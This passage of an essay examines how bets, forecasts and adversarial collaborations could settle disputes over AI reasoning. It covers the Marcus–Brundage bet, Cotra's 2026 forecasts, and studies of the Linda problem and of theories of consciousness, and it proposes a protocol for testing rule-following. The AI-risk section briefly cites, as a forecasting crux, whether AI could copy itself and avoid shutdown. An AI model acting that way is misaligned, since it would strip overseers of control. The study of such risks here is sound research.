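For the programming task, length is no longer an obstacle. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is probably longer than all the Lean code that people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The "bug-free" requirement is harder to meet, because testing can't show that no bugs remain. Lean's checker examines every step of a proof, but a program for a non-expert user has no such guarantee.

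None of the well-known successes matches the terms of the proof task, though the task looks close. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that OpenAI used Astra to formalize its Navier–Stokes proof, but the formal version doesn't match the written one. A reader of Marcus's newsletter had already asked whether AI would pass if it produced a different, valid proof that also fitted the description. Alpöge released no written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so there was nothing to convert. Requiring 20 out of 20 is also strict. A system that converts 95% of such papers correctly would pass only about 36% of the time, and one that converts 99% would pass about 82% of the time. The terms don't say whether a system that fails may try again.

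Brundage wins only if AI passes at least eight of the ten tasks, so even if it passes seven others, it must also produce a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay or a Nobel-caliber discovery. In August Cotra described AI agents' writing as still poor, so Brundage's best hope is probably the discovery. Marcus's objections to the Riemann proof suggest that he wouldn't count that proof. Brundage could instead cite OpenAI's single-prompt results from October, but someone would have to show that one of them changed its field.

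Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight passes would be strong evidence that a system's abilities are general (the "G" in AGI), but they did not say that this would show the system reasons. Subbarao Kambhampati could accept all eight passes and attribute them to approximate retrieval over a very wide range of material. Failures would be equally weak evidence about reasoning, since very few people who can reason could write an Oscar-caliber screenplay.

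The written terms have nevertheless kept the criteria in the dispute from changing. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived but did not define it. The AGI Society notes that Marcus replied by citing the same ten tasks, although AI had come much closer to passing them.

### What the odds reveal

The stakes of $20,000 against $2,000 say more about Brundage's beliefs than about Marcus's. If Brundage cared only about money, he should have accepted only if he thought his chance of winning was above 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. Marcus could expect to profit if he put Brundage's chance anywhere below 91%, so he could have signed the same text whether he thought it was 1% or 80%. Marcus and Brundage therefore added a clarification that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and that readers are "advised not to infer Gary's beliefs from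 the odds".

Brundage's terms imply a 91% chance of at least eight passes. If the ten tasks were independent and equally likely to be passed, each would need about an 89% chance of success to reach that figure. But an early forecast by 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

Even Brundage's odds are weaker evidence than they seem, because both men pledged to donate their full amounts whoever wins. The result will decide only who chooses the charities that receive the $22,000. A bettor who thinks well of the charities the other would choose risks little besides embarrassment.

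In his bet with Litt, Besiroglu risked $250 to win $750, so the bet was worth accepting if he thought his chance of winning was above 25%. He could have expected to lose and still thought it a good bet. Having two people state their probabilities, as Yudkowsky and Christiano did, is a better way to learn what they believe.

### Forecasts that missed

Some bold forecasters never agreed to a bet. Elon Musk said in 2022 that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus wrote in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* that he had offered to bet against this and had heard nothing back. Melanie Mitchell suggested registering the bet with Long Bets, the site that hosts Kapor and Kurzweil's. The offer later grew to half a million dollars (Wadhwa and Marcus, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, 2022).

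In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus raised his offer again in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk's staff did not reply when the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Musk's silence was weak evidence of doubt, because the terms heavily favored Marcus. Marcus explained in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that he could win by naming a single piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI couldn't. He added that he wouldn't have taken the bet in Musk's place either.

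Musk's forecast is one of many that *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false or mostly false. Others include:

- Aidan McLau's 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025
- Victor Taelin's offer to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year, defined as a program that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does
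- a prediction that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, when the best score turned out to be 37.2%
- a prediction that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs once it had improved for another six months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by August 2026, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true.

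These records exaggerate how often proponents are wrong. The Ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, and the review of 2025 notes that people who make striking short-term forecasts tend to expect the most from AI. Missing one forecast given a 60% probability also doesn't show that a forecaster was badly calibrated. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result counts as a solution, the event McLau predicted happened less than a year late.

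At least one forecast in the review erred in the other direction. In 2023 Jessica Taylor considered the puzzle of writing a sequence of 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. Taylor expected that by 2025 AI might solve this puzzle but would still fail at something similar that people find easy. Taylor later judged the forecast false and said it had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. This forecast is more relevant to the dispute about reasoning than most of the others, because Taylor predicted that success on one puzzle would not carry over to similar ones.

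### Ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra published ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of the year, giving five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, AI should be able to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by then. On August 13 Cotra scored all ten.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
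|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not met |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of festival standard, over ten minutes long | Not met |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or visual novel | Not met |
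| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. The ambiguous case shows that a forecast's terms may not match the ability its author had in mind. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checkable proofs, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper. Cotra had mainly been thinking of the mathematics and judged the forecast "beaten in spirit".

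The scoring also had weaknesses that an opponent would have noticed. Planned Obsolescence's January version set the standard for *Slay the Spire 2* at a win rate comparable to a top player's. In August the standard was lower, a win rate comparable to that of a top player who had been playing for 50 hours. The change didn't affect the result because AI had met neither standard. Cotra delegated much of the checking to two AI models, Fable and Sol, which gave different answers about the birthday party. Fable's answer was that AI had probably organized one without anyone documenting it. Fable also initially counted the short film as achieved, but when Cotra asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

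### How written terms fail

Vague words can cause disputes even when everyone has watched the same event. Two betting markets took bets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026, and she appeared in it. *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026) reports that one market called the appearance ambiguous and the other paid out. "Pulitzer-caliber" is much vaguer than "perform". Marcus and Brundage could make it more precise by asking experienced critics to rank a mix of AI-written books and recent Pulitzer finalists without knowing which are which.

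Rules about human help can also conflict. The Marcus–Brundage terms allow about ten person-weeks per task, but require "little or no human involvement" for the books, screenplays and discoveries. The judges will have to decide what people may do in that time. Preparing the software seems acceptable, but suggesting the key idea does not. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. It also mentions a 16-year-old who used a custom AI pipeline on her laptop to generate solutions to several conjectures. In a case like hers, judges would have to decide whether building the pipeline counts as involvement.

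Cost limits can exclude a real achievement. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took 10,000 agents 88 hours, so it would stay within a $1 million limit only if each agent cost less than about $1.14 an hour. A limit makes sense if the question is whether AI can do the work affordably, or whether it found the answer by trying an enormous number of possibilities. But an argument's cost doesn't affect whether it is sound. Cotra's rule allows AI roughly what a person would charge for the same task, which at least gives both the same limit.

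The official Olympiad challenge for AI required developers to publish their program before the contest. Yudkowsky left this rule out of his forecast because a capable but secret program would have failed it.

Judges with broad discretion can ignore such technicalities, but then the bettors are partly betting on the judges. Michael Druggan will win a $1,000 bet if Litt says on December 31, 2030, that AI has generated interesting mathematical research. Nobody can dispute how to settle that bet, but it measures only what Litt finds interesting. Litt seems to have made up his mind already, since he told Be Giant that OpenAI had solved "pretty interesting open questions". He also judged his own bet with Besiroglu, which worked because he was willing to rule against himself.

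Many forecasters measure how useful AI is. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a task counts as complete only if the author would want to use the result in practice. An AI browser that tried to move an article from Google Docs to two websites had trouble with the footnotes, and the author gives AI a 10% chance of being able to do the task by the end of 2026. That standard is sensible for someone worried about their job, but a simple conversion program could meet it without reasoning, and a system that reasons well could fail because a website is badly designed.

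Measures of output have the same problem. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* judged this "false in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines as a measure. Because Amodei had not specified how to count, a supporter of the prediction could call rejecting that measure a change of terms. However the code was counted, the percentage would not show how the AI wrote it.

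Careful wording can even favor AI. Cotra points out that people choose milestones partly for being easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI systems. Developers can also train for a task with a clear pass mark. Removing every vague word from a bet may therefore make it test a less representative sample of intellectual work.

Litt's mistake suggests one way to reduce that problem. His terms let AI succeed with whichever number theory paper it found easiest. He and Besiroglu could instead have asked the journal's editors to draw 20 theorems at random from accepted papers that were not yet public, and given the AI the statements without the proofs. The share it proved would have shown whether it could handle most of what number theorists do or only a small part. The bet would also have been about reasoning if each man had written down beforehand what share he expected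 from a system that reasons and from one that doesn't.

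## Studies designed jointly by opponents

A bet can settle whether an AI achieves something, but not how. Researchers who disagree about an explanation can instead design an experiment together, a practice the psychologist Daniel Kahneman named adversarial collaboration. He wanted it to replace the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he complained that critics typically caricature a position, refute its weakest argument and claim to have destroyed the whole position.

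### Why an agreement beforehand is not enough

Kahneman learned how hard such collaborations are from a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and run it with her. The result would come out as he expected, and within minutes she would explain why it fitted her theory after all. When she finally designed a test of his view and the result went against him, he explained why it fitted his view, and neither of them changed their mind.

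He called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because an unwelcome result seemed to make each of them cleverer. Before an experiment, people reason forward from a theory to its predictions, and they rarely think of the extra assumption that would reconcile the theory with the opposite result. Once they know the result, they can work backward to that assumption, which is much easier. People can therefore break a commitment in good faith. The counting explanation in the letter-string dispute may have arisen this way.

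Researchers can also register their predictions without involving an opponent, but a team of allies can register an easy test and pass it. Mayo (2025), in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)*, agrees with Ceci, Clark, Jussim and Williams that preregistration is not enough, because it doesn't require a team to include anyone who wants the hypothesis to fail.

Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, also thinks that data are good evidence for a hypothesis only if the test would probably have exposed the hypothesis if it was false. Fitting the data better than a rival hypothesis is not enough. Someone who tries twenty comparisons and reports only the most favorable one can get a large Bayes factor from a test that was unlikely to expose a false hypothesis. Opponents therefore need to agree in advance on which comparison will count, as well as on the probabilities.

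### Linda the bank teller

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a protocol based on their own experience. Its main steps are:

1. The opponents choose an arbiter whom both trust.
2. They design a study together and look for results that would change their minds at least somewhat.
3. Each side says how it would interpret the results it does not expect, and the arbiter writes this down.
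4. Both sides accept that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more.
5. They publish a joint article, with separate discussions of limited length if they still disagree.
6. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other withdraws.

They called the method new, then apologized in an *Erratum* (2001) after learning that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had done something similar in 1988.

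Their dispute was about a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. In earlier work by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people rated her as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group.

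Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording caused the error in versions that asked how many women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists", because "and" can combine two groups, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he thought would remove the ambiguity and the error. Kahneman predicted that the error would remain. Both expected it to disappear with "bank tellers who are feminists". Barbara Mellers arbitrated and collected the data.

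Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to one of the groups. In some experiments they also estimated the size of unrelated groups, such as high school teachers. The table gives the average estimates.

| Group | With one unrelated group | With none | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
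| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

In the initial experiment, which included one unrelated group, Kahneman correctly predicted the result for the wording "and are", but both he and Hertwig were wrong about "who are". Hertwig then proposed removing the unrelated group, and the results matched his predictions. Kahneman proposed adding several groups, and the error returned. A second story, about a man called James, produced no error in the initial experiment.

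Kahneman thought the experiments had conclusively rejected Hertwig's explanation, though he called the result without unrelated groups a complete surprise. He suggested that people think more analytically when they have only one group to consider. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one factor, but he still thought it explained that result. They wrote that they "did not agree when they began the collaboration, nor do they agree now", but they had discovered that the unrelated groups mattered, which neither had expected. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, a page in a catalog of replications, they found the error again for Linda but not for James, and found no support for the ambiguity explanation.

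### How participants remember it

Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025). About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, but serious conflicts were rare, and 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, some only under particular conditions.

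None of the 29 participants thought the results favored the other side, and five thought their opponents had not changed their minds enough. If every participant had judged the results impartially, and the sample were representative, at least a few should have thought they had lost. Some of the imbalance may be due to who replied, since Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people and heard only from those who had finished or nearly finished a project. They also suggest that people who suspect their theory is weak may avoid these projects.

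One arbiter in the survey had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results so far had not justified it, because both sides had usually exaggerated. Adversarial collaborations therefore seem better at finding the conditions under which each side is right than at producing a winner. Finding those conditions would still be useful in the dispute about AI, where both sides often make claims about "the models" in general.

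### Two theories of consciousness

The most ambitious adversarial collaboration so far tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself, and its proponents expect to find the relevant network mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, the brain makes information conscious by broadcasting it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is central to that broadcast.

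Planning began at a meeting in Seattle in March 2018, according to the project's own history, ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The researchers registered a plan before collecting data and revised it several times. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the full protocol in February 2023 in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025.

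Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They measured brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors outside the head, and electrodes already implanted inside epilepsy patients' skulls. Proponents of the two theories helped write the predictions and the criteria for passing, but neutral teams collected and analyzed the data. For the scanner and magnetic recordings, these teams refined their analysis on a third of the data, then tested the predictions on the rest.

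| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about the image? | **Predicted:** the back of the brain is enough. **Found:** adding data from the front did not help | **Predicted:** also in the prefrontal cortex. **Found:** the category was there, but not the identity, and the orientation only doubtfully |
| What happens while the image stays visible? | **Predicted:** activity at the back lasts as long as the image. **Found:** yes, at 25 of 657 electrodes, which was enough to pass | **Predicted:** a burst at the front when the image appears and another when it disappears. **Found:** this pattern at none of 655 electrodes |
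| Which areas synchronize? | **Predicted:** areas at the back, for as long as the image is visible. **Found:** only brief synchrony | **Predicted:** the front and the visual areas, briefly. **Found:** no support on the agreed measure, some on a measure added later |

The missing second burst is strong evidence against the workspace theory's prediction, because the same method detected responses to disappearing images elsewhere in the brain and strong prefrontal responses when images appeared. The missing synchrony is weaker evidence against integrated information theory, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered most.

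Ferrante and colleagues did not declare a winner. They acknowledged that they had tested claims about brain regions, not the mathematical or computational ideas at the core of each theory, so a theorist could give up the claim about a region and keep the theory. Proponents of integrated information theory objected that the team had relaxed a preregistered rule about which electrodes to include. The team did so because they had few electrodes in the right places, and they report that the stricter rule gave similar results.

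According to Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*, many outside experts signed an open letter in 2023, after the team first announced its results, arguing that integrated information theory was false and unscientific. The signatories had not agreed to the predictions, so they were not bound to accept the results.

Kahneman had predicted that the theorists would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously. Oscar Ferrante said on the podcast Brain Inspired (transcript in The Transmitter, 2025) that changing the theorists' minds had not been the aim and that one project would not be enough. Other researchers plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*).

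Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, point out that other theories of consciousness share some of the predictions that failed or succeeded, so even with more data, the experiment could challenge a theory without showing which of its rivals was right. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), from another such collaboration, warns that when every theory must have a prediction for every experiment, the parties may settle on tests of peripheral claims that none of them cares much about.

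Both problems could easily occur in a study of machine reasoning. For example, a skeptic who thinks a model retrieves single steps and links them may predict the same results as a proponent. Before designing the study, the parties would have to check that they disagree about an outcome and not only about what to call it.

### People who disagree about AI risk

Forecasters and AI experts have tried adversarial collaboration on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues describe eight weeks of discussion among 22 people in the spring of 2023. Half were worried that AI would cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe by 2100. The other half, whom the study calls skeptics, considered this very unlikely, though they weren't necessarily skeptical of machine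 reasoning. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at the study's funder and members of the effective altruism community.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. The two groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

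The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of opponents. Economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were not strong cruxes.

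This result is less surprising than it looks, because people who expect a question to settle a dispute in their favor should already have taken that into account. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%, thinks METR has an even chance of making the finding, and would raise the estimate to 28% if it did. To be consistent, they must lower the estimate to 12% if METR doesn't, because the two possible estimates have to average 20%. An arbiter can use the same arithmetic to catch participants who claim that one result would strengthen their view and the opposite result would leave it unchanged.

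Longer-term expectations explained more of the gap. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median skeptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. They gave similar probabilities, 40% for the concerned participant and 30% for the skeptic, to AI causing at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. The skeptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group gave such arguments more weight.

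The two groups' best cruxes were usually different, so research that answered one group's questions often would not have persuaded the other. In a study of reasoning, each side should therefore be able to nominate its own test. Researchers who disagree about reasoning can also run experiments to answer their questions and have the results in weeks, which Rosenberg and colleagues' participants couldn't do.

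Opponents can also write down what they agree on without running a study. In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors on *AI 2027* published a joint statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, while *AI as Normal Technology* argues that the change will be gradual. Both groups expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon and accepted that it might still fail at mundane tasks, so neither high scores nor such failures can settle their disagreement.

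### A protocol for machine reasoning

The protocol below is an illustration with invented numbers, but most of its parts follow earlier studies. It tests whether a particular model can apply rules it has just been given, even when the rules conflict with familiar ones and the problems get longer. A skeptic who thinks the model relies on problems looking familiar could take part, but one who thinks it retrieves single steps and links them would need a different test.

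| Part of the study | Practice it follows | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mellers and colleagues used an arbiter, and Ferrante and colleagues used neutral teams | One skeptic, one proponent, one arbiter and two outside labs |
| Model and harness | ARC Prize tested models with and without their developers' memory settings | One dated version of a commercial model, which keeps its private reasoning, has no code tool and gets one attempt per puzzle |
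| Problems | ARC Prize kept its test games secret | 1,000 letter puzzles that a program generates just before the test |
| Altered version | Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati disguised the names of actions | The same puzzles with two names exchanged |
| Longer version | Shojaee and colleagues made puzzles longer without changing the rules | 1,000 puzzles that need twice as many steps |
| Human baseline | Lewis and Mitchell gave people and models the same altered puzzles | 200 adults with pen and paper |
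| Written steps | Jia and Mu changed a step and deleted everything after it | 200 puzzles, with the developer's help |
| Inside the network | Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's unspoken steps | A similar experiment on an open-weight model |
| Further studies | Mellers and colleagues allowed each side one more experiment | One each, within three months |

In one example puzzle, the solver has to turn PQRS into PSRQ using three operations. "Rotate" moves the first letter to the end, "swap" exchanges the second and third letters, and "switch" turns every P into Q and every Q into P. One solution is to rotate (QRSP), swap (QSRP) and switch (PSRQ). In the altered version, "rotate" and "swap" exchange meanings, so the solution becomes swap, rotate, switch. A solver that uses the usual meanings will give the old answer, which now produces RPSQ.

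Before each altered puzzle, the solver would have to say what "rotate" does to a single string, as in the comprehension checks that Wu and colleagues used. People may find the swapped names confusing too, so the study needs to measure how much their scores fall.

The model would count as coping with a change if its score fell at most ten points more than people's. If people and the model each gave 1,000 answers to every version and scored about 70%, the difference between their drops would have a standard error of about three points, or somewhat more because each person would answer several puzzles. With a ten-point limit, a model that coped as well as people would therefore rarely fail by chance, and a model whose true drop was 20 points larger than people's would rarely pass. A trial run would have to confirm that both the model and people could solve most of the ordinary puzzles, because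 a score that starts near zero can't fall by much.

To check whether the model uses its written steps, the labs would change a letter in one of the strings it had written and let it continue. The model would count as using its steps if, in most cases, it pointed out the change or gave operations that lead from the changed string to the target. The experiment inside an open-weight network would not affect the verdict, because a failure might come from the method and a success might not apply to the commercial model.

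Before the test, each side would enter how likely every outcome is if the model applies the rules it is given, and how likely it is if the model relies on familiarity. Each column of these probabilities has to add up to 100%. The last two columns assume that the skeptic initially sees a 10% chance that the model applies the rules and the proponent an 80% chance.

| Outcome | Skeptic: if it applies the rules | Skeptic: if it relies on familiarity | Proponent: if it applies the rules | Proponent: if it relies on familiarity | Skeptic's belief afterward | Proponent's belief afterward |
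|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copes with both changes and uses its written steps | 50% | 10% | 60% | 5% | 36% | 98% |
| Copes with both changes but doesn't use its written steps | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 86% |
| Copes with exchanged names but not with longer puzzles | 25% | 30% | 20% | 25% | 8% | 76% |
| Doesn't cope with exchanged names | 15% | 40% | 5% | 60% | 4% | 25% |

Filling in the table would be useful even if nobody ran the study. With these numbers, the skeptic would become more skeptical and the proponent more confident if a model handled both changes but its answers did not depend on its written steps. The arbiter could point this out while the two sides could still redesign the check. The result in the third row would hardly change either one's view, so a study likely to produce it would not be worth running.

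A complete success would raise the skeptic's belief only to 36%, but a second success in an independent study with the same probabilities would raise it to 74%. The skeptic can promise to publish these figures and update by them, but can't reasonably promise to be convinced by one study. Each side would also write a paragraph on what it would say in public after each outcome. If the losing side thought of a new explanation, as Treisman and Kahneman did, it could enter new predictions and then use its further experiment to test the explanation.

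The parties would also have to agree on what counts as applying rules. A model might solve the puzzles by trying one sequence of operations after another, and some people would do the same. If the skeptic considers this mere search, they should say so before the study, when the parties can still choose puzzles with too many possible sequences to try.

### Representatives, deadlines and access

Participants in such a study speak only for themselves. Mitchell, Kambhampati and Marcus doubt different things for different reasons, and none could concede on behalf of the others. The open letter about consciousness shows that even a careful agreement can mean little to people who did not sign it. The arbiter could reduce this problem by publishing the empty table and inviting anyone to fill it in before the test. If fifty skeptics did so, a success on the test would show how far each should change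 their view, and readers could see who had declined to commit. If a camp's leading figures refuse to take part, Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting those figures' less prominent collaborators.

Researchers also struggle to finish studying a model before its developer replaces it. The consciousness project took seven years, but brains did not change in that time. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, rose from under 1% to over 60% in about six months. A paper that spends a year in peer review will be about an obsolete model, so a skeptic or a proponent can dismiss it.

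The slow parts of the protocol, negotiating the design and testing people, don't depend on the model, so the parties need to do them only once. After that, the labs could run each new model within days on fresh puzzles from the same program, and the parties could enter new probabilities for it. They should commit themselves to a result for a named model and say separately whether they expect the next one to do better. Strict deadlines would also help, though Mellers and colleagues wanted them for a different reason, that delay breeds discord.

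The most serious obstacle is that only the developer can run the check on a commercial model's written steps. The arbiter would therefore have to choose the changes and keep the right to publish the result, whatever it was. The developer might refuse because the raw text could help competitors or the result might be embarrassing.

If a company refused the check on written steps, nobody could tell the first two outcomes in the table apart, so the parties would have to combine them. The skeptic would then give the model a 60% chance of coping with both changes if it applies the rules and a 30% chance if it relies on familiarity. If the model did cope with both, the skeptic's belief that it applies the rules would rise from 10% to 18%, half as high as after a full success. The proponent's would still reach 95%. A company that wants to persuade skeptics therefore has a reason to allow the check,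 but one that only wants to reassure people who already believe in its model has very little.
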